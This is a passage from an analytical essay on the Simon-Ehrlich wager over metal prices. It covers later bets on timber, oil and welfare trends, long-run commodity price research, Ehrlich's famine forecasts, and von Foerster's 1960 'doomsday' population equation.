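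Some causes affected the prices of all five metals. *Betting the Future of the Planet*, the closing chapter of Sabin's (2013) history of the bet, notes that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and that Simon might not have won if the bet had started at another date. Refining metal takes a lot of energy, and the price of oil had doubled in 1979. A recession then slowed industrial demand in the first half of the 1980s.

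The Ehrlichs emphasized both points, but neither is quite as strong as they thought. They described oil as unprecedentedly cheap in 1990, which is wrong for the month the bet was settled, because the price had risen sharply after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. A recession early in the 1980s cannot by itself explain low prices after almost eight years of growth in the United States. A more plausible version of this argument is that the high prices of the 1970s encouraged mining companies to open more mines than a slower-growing industry needed. Sabin describes such a cycle, in which high prices attract investment that leads to a glut. Simon could fairly cite the glut as an example of his mechanism, though such gluts are temporary.

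The result of the bet does not show how much each cause contributed to the fall in prices, because most of them pushed prices in the same direction over the same ten years. Tin's special history did not decide the winner, since Ehrlich would still have owed about $350 if the price of tin had exactly kept up with inflation.

### The bet as a short sale

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, read the bet as a short sale, in which the seller agrees to sell something he does not own and profits if its price falls before he has to deliver it. In effect, Simon had sold the five metals to Ehrlich's group for delivery in 1990 at their 1980 price plus inflation. The buyers then had to pay $1,580 for metals that Simon could buy for $1,004. On this reading, it is natural that the cheque was in 1990 dollars, because the buyers would have paid on delivery that year.

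Emmett and Grabowski then asked how well each man had invested, given what he could have known in 1980. By that standard, Simon looks careless. He believed that raw materials in general were becoming cheaper, so he should have proposed betting on as many as possible, because chance price movements would largely cancel out. Instead he let his opponents pick five, so a strike or a boom in one of them could have lost him the bet even if he was right about the general trend.

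Ehrlich's choices were not very good either. His five metals followed the commodity market as a whole less closely than other baskets would have, which is surprising given his confidence that the whole market would rise. He could have done better at the same level of risk by combining the metals in different proportions. A basket chosen to follow the market as closely as possible would also have lost the bet. So would a widely diversified one, though it might have saved him a few hundred dollars.

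They also simulated the bet many times. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post on the article, quotes the result that Simon won 37% of the time and Ehrlich 63%. A different model of prices would give different odds, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one. Still, if these odds are roughly right, Simon's one win is not very impressive. Economists who reran the bet over actual past decades have also found many in which Ehrlich would have won.

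Simon had allowed any date more than a year away, so he has little ground to object to the short period. But he and Ehrlich were both making claims about the long run, and ten years of metal prices contain a lot of noise.

### Ehrlich's replies and Meadows's list

Ehrlich did not treat the defeat as evidence against his larger view. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said, in a reply that Meadows quoted. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and remarks, as he passes the tenth floor, how well things are going. He still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually but called this a minor point. He worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do.

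The comparison illustrates overshoot vividly, but it creates a problem for Ehrlich. If prices stay low until the last moment, he had little reason in 1980 to expect them to rise within ten years. A rise would also have been poor evidence for his view, so he cannot consistently count a rise as support while dismissing a fall as meaningless.

Meadows collected the explanations scientists were giving at the time. Some thought technology had overcome geological limits and always would. Others thought Simon had been lucky with his timing, because commodity prices are cyclical and would rise again. Simon had already offered to repeat the bet for $20,000 with anyone who believed this. A third group thought Ehrlich had bet on the wrong thing. They believed that governments, cartels and speculators influence prices, which have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a deposit is nearly exhausted.

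The third group said Ehrlich should have chosen a physical measure, such as ore grade, the capital needed to produce a ton of metal, the effort needed to find the next deposit, or the environmental damage from mining. Meadows remarked that such numbers were hard to obtain. Another problem, which she did not mention, was that Simon had never denied that miners would turn to poorer ore. He claimed they would learn to mine it more cheaply, so a fall in ore grade would not have changed his mind.

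She thought all the explanations were probably partly right and the bet had changed no minds. Her column also described a bet won by the side warning of environmental harm. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, had wagered $100 that at least one of the years 1990, 1991 and 1992 would be the warmest on record by three separate measures. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who doubted the greenhouse warnings, took the bet and lost it within six months. He responded much as Ehrlich had, though the two were on opposite sides. "I think he lucked out," Ellsaesser said, adding that his opinion had not changed.

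Ehrlich may have conceded more in private. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a friend of thirty years recalls him admitting that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets can drive down commodity prices. He told the friend, "Show me someone who hasn't changed their mind in thirty years ..." This is the account of one sympathetic friend, written just after Ehrlich's death, but it is specific and not especially flattering. The admission was also limited, since Sabin quotes a 2011 interview in which Ehrlich still expected people to "destroy their life support systems" and society to collapse as a result.

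### The rematch that never took place

On 12 May 1995 Simon issued a new challenge in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. He said that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, in the United States and worldwide, and offered to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, replied in the same newspaper three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. They named 15 trends and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would get worse between 1994 and 2004.

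They predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the atmosphere, more ozone near the ground, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. They expected less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood and ocean fish per person, along with less tropical rainforest and fewer species. The remaining three predictions were more deaths from AIDS, a continuing decline in sperm counts, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

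Simon refused. In 1996, Schneider wrote in *APS News*, a newspaper for physicists, and quoted Simon's explanation that he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". Simon compared the dispute to sport, saying he would predict that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics than at the last, but his opponents wanted to bet on the state of the track, the weather or the officials. He suggested betting on life expectancy, disease, food supply and food prices instead, but Ehrlich and Schneider declined. They argued that Simon himself had called all trends favourable, and that the bad trends were the ones people needed to fix.

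Each side had a point about the wording. Simon's offer mentioned human welfare, which the amount of nitrous oxide in the air measures only indirectly at best. But he had made the offer alongside a sweeping claim about environmental welfare, and rising pollution would contradict that claim. Legal Planet adds that anyone whose lungs suffer from air pollution will find it hard to see it as unrelated to welfare.

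Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. For 2004 they gave 11 trends to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, and left three undecided because the data were too poor. If the undecided trends had cancelled out, Simon would have owed $10,000. With more recent figures, the score became nine to three in Ehrlich and Schneider's favour, with three still undecided. Deaths from AIDS, for example, were higher in 2004 than in 1994 but fell sharply afterwards.

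Desrochers and colleagues also checked the measures that Simon had preferred, and he would have won on nearly all of them. A child born in 2004 could expect to live 68.7 years, compared with 66.1 for one born in 1994, and by 2018 life expectancy had reached 72.6. People had more calories to eat, and they ate 7% more fish per head in 2004 than in 1994, including farmed fish. The exception was skin cancer, which became slightly more common. They concluded that Simon's optimism had been "largely validated".

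*A Re-Look at 'The Bet' (Simon, Ehrlich, and Paul Sabin)* (Desrochers, 2026) plainly favors Simon, praising his character and accusing Ehrlich of "crude Malthusianism". This sympathy makes the eleven-to-one score more credible, since the score went against Simon's side, but it is also a reason for caution about the paper's overall verdict, which depends on treating Simon's measures as more relevant.

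The score is less damaging to Simon than it looks, because his own view implied several of the 15 trends. World population grew by about 14% in those ten years, so cropland per person would shrink unless farmers cleared new land at the same pace. If each hectare yields more, people can eat better from less land. Families that can afford gas or electricity burn less firewood. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this objection in *Truth Serum* and notes that even the growing gap between rich and poor is compatible with progress for most people.

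The same objection applies to Simon's list, since people would also live longer and have ample food in the early stages of overshoot. Simon's measures are strong evidence against Ehrlich's prediction of famines in the 1970s, but much weaker evidence against a collapse in the middle of this century. Each side had proposed measures on which it expected to win, and for many of these the two views did not predict different results.

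Simon gave other reasons for refusing, besides his preference for direct measures of welfare. He thought pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up, so a bad decade in Asia would prove little. He also blamed many environmental problems on governments that interfered with markets or failed to secure property rights. This explanation keeps those problems from counting against his theory, but it also narrows what the theory can predict. If overfishing continues because nobody owns the ocean, human inventiveness alone will not settle the outcome, which depends on whether governments can create suitable rights or rules.

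Caplan defends Simon's refusal, arguing that a bet is informative only if both sides agree beforehand that the measure is relevant. Anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them. He also thinks that the prospect of losing money made Ehrlich more careful, since the 15 predictions contain none of the extravagance of *The Population Bomb*. That seems right, but the same caution led Ehrlich and Schneider to choose trends they were likely to win on and to leave out the claim that had made Ehrlich famous, that civilisation was heading for collapse.

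The Ehrlichs came to think of the whole business as "betting foolishness". In a passage that Econlib reproduces, they say they had hoped Simon would retract his claims, pay up, or show the public that he would not back his own rhetoric. They say he did the last. They called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future".

### Timber and oil

In 1996 David South, a professor of forestry at Auburn University in Alabama, bet Simon $1,000 that the real price of pine timber would not fall over the next five years. Prices rose, and in 1997 Simon decided they were unlikely to fall back in time and paid early. He died the following February, and prices stayed above their 1996 level, as he had come to expect. The loss attracted far less notice than his victory over Ehrlich.

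South then turned to oil. In 1999, when a barrel cost about $12 and *The Economist* had raised the possibility that it would fall to $5, he offered to bet that it would cost more than $12 in 2010. No economist accepted. In October 2000, with oil at about $30, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi of the University of the West Indies bet him $1,000 that the real price would fall to $25 by 2010. Oil was at about $81 in January 2010, when Madjd-Sadjadi paid him $1,242, the $1,000 stake adjusted for inflation.

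The journalist John Tierney, a friend and admirer of Simon, had better luck. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, was warning that Saudi Arabia's oil production would soon decline. Simmons bet $5,000 that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average at least $200 in 2010, measured in 2005 dollars. Tierney took the other side and shared his stake with Simon's widow, Rita. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010), he admits he knew little about Saudi oil and was following Simon's rule of betting against predictions of scarcity.

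For a while Simmons seemed to be winning. Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, then fell below $50 during the financial crisis. It averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost.

Madjd-Sadjadi and Simmons lost opposite bets in the same year, when oil was at about $80. Madjd-Sadjadi needed a price of $25, and Simmons needed $200. Simmons was right that oil would become more expensive. Its price rose by about 9% in real terms, so he would have won on the terms that Simon gave Ehrlich in 1980, under which any real increase counted.

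## What longer price records show

Well before Simon proposed his bet, the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had studied a much longer record in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They estimated how much labour and capital American farmers, miners and foresters used per unit of output between 1870 and 1957. They reasoned that if the best land and ores were running out, each bushel or tonne should take more labour and capital to produce. In mining, the amount instead fell by about three quarters. Forestry was the main exception.

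Norgaard (1986), in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, complained that other economists had treated this first analysis as conclusive. Barnett and Morse counted only the labour and capital that producers employed themselves, while farms and mines were buying more and more fuel, fertiliser and contract work. If a farmer dismissed two labourers and paid a contractor to bring in the harvest, they would count the farm as using less labour, even though the contractor was now doing the work.

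Costs could also have fallen because prospectors found the best deposits late. This would contradict the usual assumption, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, that people use the richest land or ore first. Harold Barger and Sam Schurr had observed in 1944 that American oil companies kept moving to new fields, where each well yielded more than in the old ones. These gains end when no richer fields remain to be found, whereas a better drilling method stays useful. Barnett and Morse's figures do not separate the two kinds of gain.

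### Reruns of the bet

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet with prices from 1900 to 2007. For every possible starting year, they calculated how much a basket with equal dollar amounts of the five metals would have changed in value over ten years, adjusting for inflation with the consumer price index. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. With 25-year bets, he would have won 59.0% of 83, with an average gain of 13.8%. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for him. Ehrlich's odds of winning had been similar in the simulations in *Better lucky than good*.

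These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the bets overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1951 to 1961, so the results are far from independent. The whole record holds only about ten separate decades and four separate 25-year periods. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, compared with about 2% for 60 or more heads in 98 tosses, so Ehrlich's lead could easily be chance. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues quote, used ten separate decades and found that Simon would have won five.

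Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data treated each metal as a separate bet, decade by decade since 1900, and also found a roughly even split. Some of the difference from Kiel's result probably comes from betting on a basket of metals instead of on each one separately. Suppose two metals are each as likely to double in price as to halve over ten years, independently of each other. Ehrlich would win a bet on either one half the time. But if he buys $200 of each, and one doubles while the other halves, his $400 becomes $500 and he wins. He loses only if both halve, so he wins three times out of four. His average gain is 25%, although neither metal tends to become more expensive. Real metals usually swing less than this and tend to move together, which makes the advantage smaller. Still, an average gain of 10.5% per decade is compatible with prices that have no long-run trend.

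In *Luck or insight?*, Pooley and Tupy (2020) sided with Simon. Using data up to 2019 and leaving out war years, they found that he would have won 69.9% of the time. The exclusion is hard to assess. Armies need a lot of nickel and tungsten, so a bet that ends in wartime tends to favour Ehrlich, while one that starts in wartime tends to favour Simon. Wartime prices may be a poor guide to how scarce ore is, but so may prices during a building boom, and nobody proposes leaving those out.

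Pooley and Tupy also calculated the basket's "time price", the hours a person must work to buy it. It fell by 87.2% between 1900 and 2019, so an hour's pay bought nearly eight times as much metal by the end. Most of the fall reflects higher wages. If a metal's price only keeps up with inflation while wages grow 1.7% a year faster, its time price falls by about 87% in 119 years. The time price is a sensible measure of whether workers can afford metal, which mattered a great deal to Simon. But it would also fall for a metal that was becoming scarcer, as long as wages rose faster than its price. The bettors had agreed to correct for inflation, and by that standard the century is much closer to a draw.

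The result also depends on the year the record ends. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, imagined a single bet starting in 1900 and judged that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years. Then China industrialised and prices rose. By 2024 copper and nickel were still cheaper than in 1900, but chromium and tin were not. His main data set omits tungsten. Kiel and colleagues' data stop in 2007, in the middle of that price boom, which helps Ehrlich in the last few of their bets.

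Prices in 2026 would change the score again. Copper reached $13,310 a tonne in January, and tin also set a record, according to *Copper price extends hot start to year, tin price breaks record* (2026). The World Bank (2026) reported an all-time monthly high in its index of metal and mineral prices in May. It attributed the high to the conflict in the Middle East, trouble at mines and government limits on output while demand held up. These records are not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices have nearly quadrupled since the bet began in September 1980, so tin would have to cost more than $70,000 a tonne to match its real price then.

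Nickel and tungsten show how far governments can move a price. In July nickel fell to a six-month low of $16,070 a tonne on rumours that Indonesia would let miners dig more ore, then recovered when the Indonesian energy ministry denied the rumours, S&P Global (2026) reported. In November, tungsten cost 3.74 times as much in the West as in China, according to AZoMining's *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds* (2026). The amount of tungsten in the Earth's crust is the same for both sets of buyers, so it can hardly explain the gap. A new bet on tungsten this year would have to specify which price to use.

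### The long-run trend and its cycles

The five metals in the bet are a small sample of commodities. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017) collected real prices for 40 commodities, most of them from 1850 onwards, and separated slow trends from shorter swings. The table gives its estimates of how far the trend had moved by 2015 for four of the bet's metals, with oil and wheat for comparison.

| Change in trend of real price to 2015 | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
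|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | +60% | +173% | +49% |
| Copper | −29% | +7% | 0% |
| Nickel | −50% | +15% | −8% |
| Tin | +8% | −28% | −32% |
| Oil | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Wheat | −81% | −77% | −59% |

Jacks thinks economists have underrated the contrast between things people grow, most of which have become much cheaper, and things they take out of the ground. This contrast makes it hard to give one answer for all resources. Wheat, which Malthus would have worried about, has fallen in price far more than the metals Ehrlich chose.

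Jacks combined the commodities into one index, weighting each by the value of its world production in 1975. *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024) extended the index to 2023, when it stood 47% higher than in 1950, a rise of about half a percent a year. An earlier version with weights from 2011 had risen by 192% since 1950, according to *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*. That version covered fewer commodities, but the choice of weights also matters a great deal. Oil made up 24% of the total value in 1975 and 36% in 2011, and weights from a late year give more influence to the commodities whose prices have risen most. When Jacks left energy out, the long-run rise in the price of commodities extracted from the ground was much weaker.

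The consumer price index introduces another uncertainty. If statisticians do not fully allow for improvements in goods such as cars and televisions, they overstate inflation. This understates any rise in the real price of copper, whose quality has not changed. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate put the overstatement of inflation at about 1.1 percentage points a year. An error of one point a year would mean that a real price that looked flat for fifty years had really risen by 64%. Jacks found that using other common measures of inflation did not change his results much, but those measures may share part of the same error. Correcting the error would also have reduced Simon's winnings.

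The swings are large compared with these slow trends. Jacks found cycles in which prices stay well above trend for years or decades. He attributes them to periods when whole countries industrialise and build cities faster than mines and oil fields can expand. New supply eventually arrives, and prices drop back to the trend or below it. Most cycles take between 10 and 20 years to reach their peak. In his overall index, one cycle ran from 1965 to 1996, so Simon's bet took place in its second half. The next began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was close to its low point in 2023. The outcome of a ten-year bet therefore depends heavily on where in a cycle it starts. Jacks's trend is also uncertain, because he counts any movement that takes longer than 70 years as trend, and 165 years of prices contain only two such spans.

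The best evidence for the adaptation view comes from comparing prices with output. The world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, according to Our World in Data, while population has grown about fivefold. Yet real metal prices have, on the whole, fluctuated around a fairly steady level. A tight geological constraint should have driven them far above their 1900 level. Ritchie thinks the bet itself was a poor test, but the long record brought her closer to Simon's view. The record does not support Simon's stronger claim that shortages leave materials cheaper than before.

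### Whether supply or demand moves prices

A flood in a copper mine and a building boom can both raise the price of copper, but the flood reduces the amount sold while the boom increases it. Capliez and colleagues used this difference to sort the causes of price changes for up to 65 minerals since 1900. For each mineral, they tracked yearly world output, the real price in the United States, and an index of dry cargo shipping costs, which tend to rise when the world economy is busy.

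Their model treats an unexpected change as a supply shock if output and price move in opposite directions. If output, price and freight rates all rise, that suggests higher aggregate demand, meaning demand across the whole economy. If output and price rise but freight rates do not, the likely cause is higher demand for that mineral in particular, perhaps from a new use for it. Few years fit one pattern neatly, so the economists gave the model a range of plausible responses, based partly on earlier estimates of how much output and price affect each other, and used the data to narrow the range.

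Demand accounted for most of the price movement. From 1998 to 2020, demand for particular minerals explained 57% of the price variation that the model traced to shocks, aggregate demand 27%, and supply 16%. Supply's overall share was highest during the First World War, at 26%. Among the metals in the bet, supply explained 12% of the variation for nickel, 15% for copper and 21% for tin in the latest period. Its share for tin had been 35% before the First World War.

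Some of these results are more robust than others. When Capliez and colleagues replaced freight rates with world economic output, demand for particular minerals still mattered most, at 64% in the latest period. But supply then mattered more than aggregate demand in every period, the reverse of the main result. They also loosened the model's starting assumptions in several ways and report that the ranking held. Two of these checks use different assumptions but give figures that are identical to two decimal places throughout, which suggests a mistake in at least one of them.

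Capliez and colleagues conclude that scarcity has not been the main force behind mineral prices. That counts against a version of the limits view in which depletion keeps reducing output and pushing prices up. It counts less against the view that demand is outgrowing what mines can deliver, because the model would treat such a squeeze as a demand shock. It would also treat hoarding by traders who fear a future shortage as a demand shock. A slow decline in ore quality that everyone foresees might not register as a shock at all.

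Capliez and colleagues found that real prices in recent years have mostly been below their long-run average, which is more relevant to slow depletion. Jacks's index rises instead, but much of that rise comes from oil and gas, which Capliez and colleagues left out of their study of minerals from gypsum to helium.

Simon's mechanism also requires producers to raise output when prices are high. Capliez and colleagues found that world output responds only weakly in the short run, and less than it used to. Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, found a stronger response in data from 318 mines in 43 countries. When demand raised a mineral's price by 1%, these mines produced about 0.5% more within a year, and the increase lasted for at least five years. Mines near armed conflicts responded less. The sample includes few Chinese mines, and the average mainly reflects silver,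 copper and nickel. The finding supports the first step of Simon's argument, that high prices increase supply, but it cannot show that prices end up lower than they started.

### What a price can reveal

All of this research assumes that a price contains information about scarcity. Richard Norgaard, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked that assumption in a 1990 article, *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity*. He argued that if the people who own and trade a resource know how scarce it is, the price will reflect their knowledge, but an economist could simply ask them. If they do not know, the price is as likely to reflect their ignorance as the true state of the resource. Nobody can tell which case applies without already knowing how scarce the resource is.

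If all the owners of a metal believe the world has enough for 200 years when it has enough for only 40, they will keep selling it at a low price, and an economist who studies the price will conclude that the metal is plentiful.

Economists can answer the first half of the dilemma with an argument that Friedrich Hayek made in 1945. Prices combine knowledge that is spread among many people. A geologist in Chile knows about one copper deposit, and a cable manufacturer in Germany knows how easily he could switch to aluminium. Neither could say how scarce copper is, so asking them would not replace watching the price. Economists also doubt that a physical measure would do better. Carl Kaysen, in a passage that Norgaard quotes from 1972, wrote that resources are "properly measured in economic, not physical, terms". Rock containing half a percent copper, for example, was waste until miners could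 process it profitably, and then it became ore.

Hayek's argument works less well for undiscovered deposits and methods not yet invented, because nobody has any knowledge of them for prices to combine. But a long price record can test what past mine owners believed, which a single year's price cannot do. Owners in 1900 may have had no idea how much copper the world contained. If they had badly overestimated it, however, mines would have failed to keep up with demand and prices would have soared at some point in the next 120 years. Prices did not soar, even as output grew 40-fold. Norgaard's objection still applies in full to what today's owners believe about the next century.

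Norgaard wanted economists to combine prices with evidence from the natural sciences. Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues went some way towards this in *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, using data on 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015. They reasoned that a mineral is unlikely to be near exhaustion if its output is not falling, its price is not rising, and its reserves are keeping pace with output. Most of the minerals met these conditions. Output had generally grown, and only thallium, a minor metal, showed a clear upward trend in price. The typical mineral had reserves equal to about 50 years of production throughout the period.

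The steady figure of 50 years of reserves is a poor guide to when a mineral will run out, although it does show that companies have so far replaced what they dug up. Reserves are deposits that companies have identified and can extract at a profit, so they depend partly on the price. Pretis and colleagues suggest that the figure may reflect how far ahead companies plan. A firm with 50 years of ore has little reason to pay for more exploration.

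The absence of a price trend is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a mineral's price typically changes by 15% from one year to the next, the average yearly change over 58 years is uncertain by about two percentage points in either direction. A price could rise by 2% a year, more than tripling over the period, and the trend would still be indistinguishable from chance. Pretis and colleagues point out that their methods did detect growth in output, but output grows more steadily than prices. Pooling all 48 minerals reduces the uncertainty, and the pooled price trend was slightly upward but still too small to distinguish from zero.

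Price records can test predictions about when prices will change and by how much, such as Ehrlich's expectation that growing demand would soon make metals much more expensive. Over the twentieth century, that prediction did badly for most metals, while a similar prediction for oil did better. Price records are a poor test of whether prices will rise in the future, since prices can fall before they rise, and they leave out damage that nobody pays for.

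How long copper supplies last depends heavily on how fast production grows. Mine production has increased 40-fold since 1900, or about 3% a year, to roughly 23 million tonnes a year. Capliez and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 to 7.5 billion recoverable tonnes, which would last for more than two centuries at the current level of production. If production kept growing at 3% a year, miners would extract it all in about 65 to 80 years. Recycling, substitutes and slower growth in demand could delay that considerably, and an economist would expect rising prices to encourage all three.

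## Forecasts of famine and collapse compared with what happened

Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* with forecasts that anyone could check within a few years. Genetic Literacy Project (2026), a hostile article written after his death, quotes the best-known ones: hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". Later in the book he was less definite. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Christian campaign group American Vision, that optimists expected the current level of misery to last perhaps two decades, while pessimists expected massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists.

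### Famine, food and deaths since 1968

The fear was reasonable at the time. Around the middle of the twentieth century, half the world's people lived on fewer than 2,250 kilocalories a day, according to The New Atlantis' *Breakfast for Eight Billion*, and the population was growing faster than ever before. The table shows what happened next, in rounded world figures from the United Nations and its Food and Agriculture Organization.

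| World | 1968 | 1980 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 3.5 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Food supply per person (kilocalories a day) | 2,300 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Births per woman | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The death rate is the clearest test of Ehrlich's forecast because it does not depend on how anyone defines famine. It fell by about a quarter in the years when he expected it to rise.

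Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, most of them in Cambodia and Bangladesh, so the forecast of "hundreds of millions" was about fifty times too high. In the 2010s famines killed 1.1 million, according to Our World in Data figures cited by the Genetic Literacy Project. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* recounts that Ehrlich expected India to be among the first countries to starve. He wrote that it could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population had grown by that many by about 1982, and its harvests had kept pace.

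Ehrlich's forecast is closer to the truth if it counts deaths from chronic undernourishment and the diseases it worsens, as well as deaths in famines. *The Real Population Bomb*, an attack on Ehrlich from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites an estimate by the Hunger Project, a charity, that 41,000 people a day starved to death in 1977. That would be about 15 million a year, or 150 million in a decade, nearly all of them outside famines. But Ehrlich had forecast a sharp increase, and these deaths were becoming rarer. The charity's later figure was 24,000 a day, for a larger population.

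Chronic hunger has also become less common. An encyclopedia entry on *The Population Bomb* reports that the undernourished share of the world's people fell from 33% to about 16% by 2010, when 925 million were hungry. Those shares probably refer to developing countries only, since 925 million was about 13% of the world's population, but the fall is large on either basis.

The Pulitzer Center also says that Ehrlich later forecast 65 million starvation deaths in the United States. That number comes from a fictional history of the future he wrote for a magazine in 1970, so it is weaker evidence of what he expected.

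The entry on *The Population Bomb* also quotes the Ehrlichs' later admission that their scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", because they had underestimated how resilient the world was. Other papers that took the limits view kept the forecast but changed its date or the definition of famine. Schade and Pimentel (2009), in *Population crash*, described a "perpetual famine" that had already begun, and counted half of humanity as malnourished, including people short of protein or vitamins. Ehrlich and Harte (2015) warned that only profound changes in most of civilisation could avoid "an unprecedented famine". They gave no date, so their warning is much harder to refute than the one from 1968.

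### The equation that sent population to infinity

Eight years before Ehrlich's book, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. The title gave the date on which world population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

In exponential growth, each person adds the same amount to the population however many others there are, so the doubling time stays constant. Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed instead that people help one another to survive. A larger population can organise itself better against hunger and disease, so its growth rate rises with its size:

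dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

N is the population, and a and k are constants. The solution is a curve that reaches infinity at a definite time. With the values that best fitted 24 historical estimates, it was:

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years. Because the exponent is almost one, population doubles each time the time left until 2026.87 halves, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the doubling time would have shrunk to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

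The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only about 7%, partly because it had three adjustable numbers, but the pattern behind it was real. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth had sped up with population size over most of a million years. His explanation was close to Simon's theory of invention. DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that von Foerster rejected Malthus. He assumed that ingenuity would keep people fed and expected them to be "squeezed to death" instead.

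| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Writers disagree about when the curve stopped matching world population. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break at about 2000. But the growth rate fell below what the curve requires much earlier, in about 1975. The formula sets yearly growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s. Population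 was still ahead of the curve in 1975, so it took almost twenty more years to fall behind.

During those years, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the equation was doing well. Umpleby's own list of articles includes "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in 1987. By then, the population had been growing more slowly than the formula predicted for more than a decade.

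The equation failed because parents had fewer children. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. One reader had seen this possibility in 1960, and her prediction was closer to the next sixty years than the equation was. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes her letter, which MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers. The woman, from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, was pregnant again in middle age against her wishes. She wrote that overpopulation would soon resolve itself if the law let women have only the children they wanted.

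Von Foerster may not have meant the date seriously. The formula gave a range of five and a half years on either side, and he picked a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe the outcome. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted people to limit population growth themselves instead of waiting for finite resources to do it. Von Foerster's paper proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would roughly halve the birth rate. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no single authority controlled it.

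Demographers objected, among other things, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn's prediction that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong about the record, since the forecast stayed close to the actual population for three decades. But the demographers' own method, which projects births and deaths separately, was more accurate. In 1958 the United Nations used it to forecast about 6.3 billion people for 2000. The actual population was 6.1 billion, and the paper's forecast was 6.9 billion.

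### Fertility and the newest projections

The average woman had about four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 today, as the German demographer Frank Swiaczny explains in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children and because people live longer.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. According to the United Nations (2024) press release, the central projection rises to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100, about 700 million fewer than the UN expected ten years before. Our World in Data (2026) was still using this edition in August 2026.

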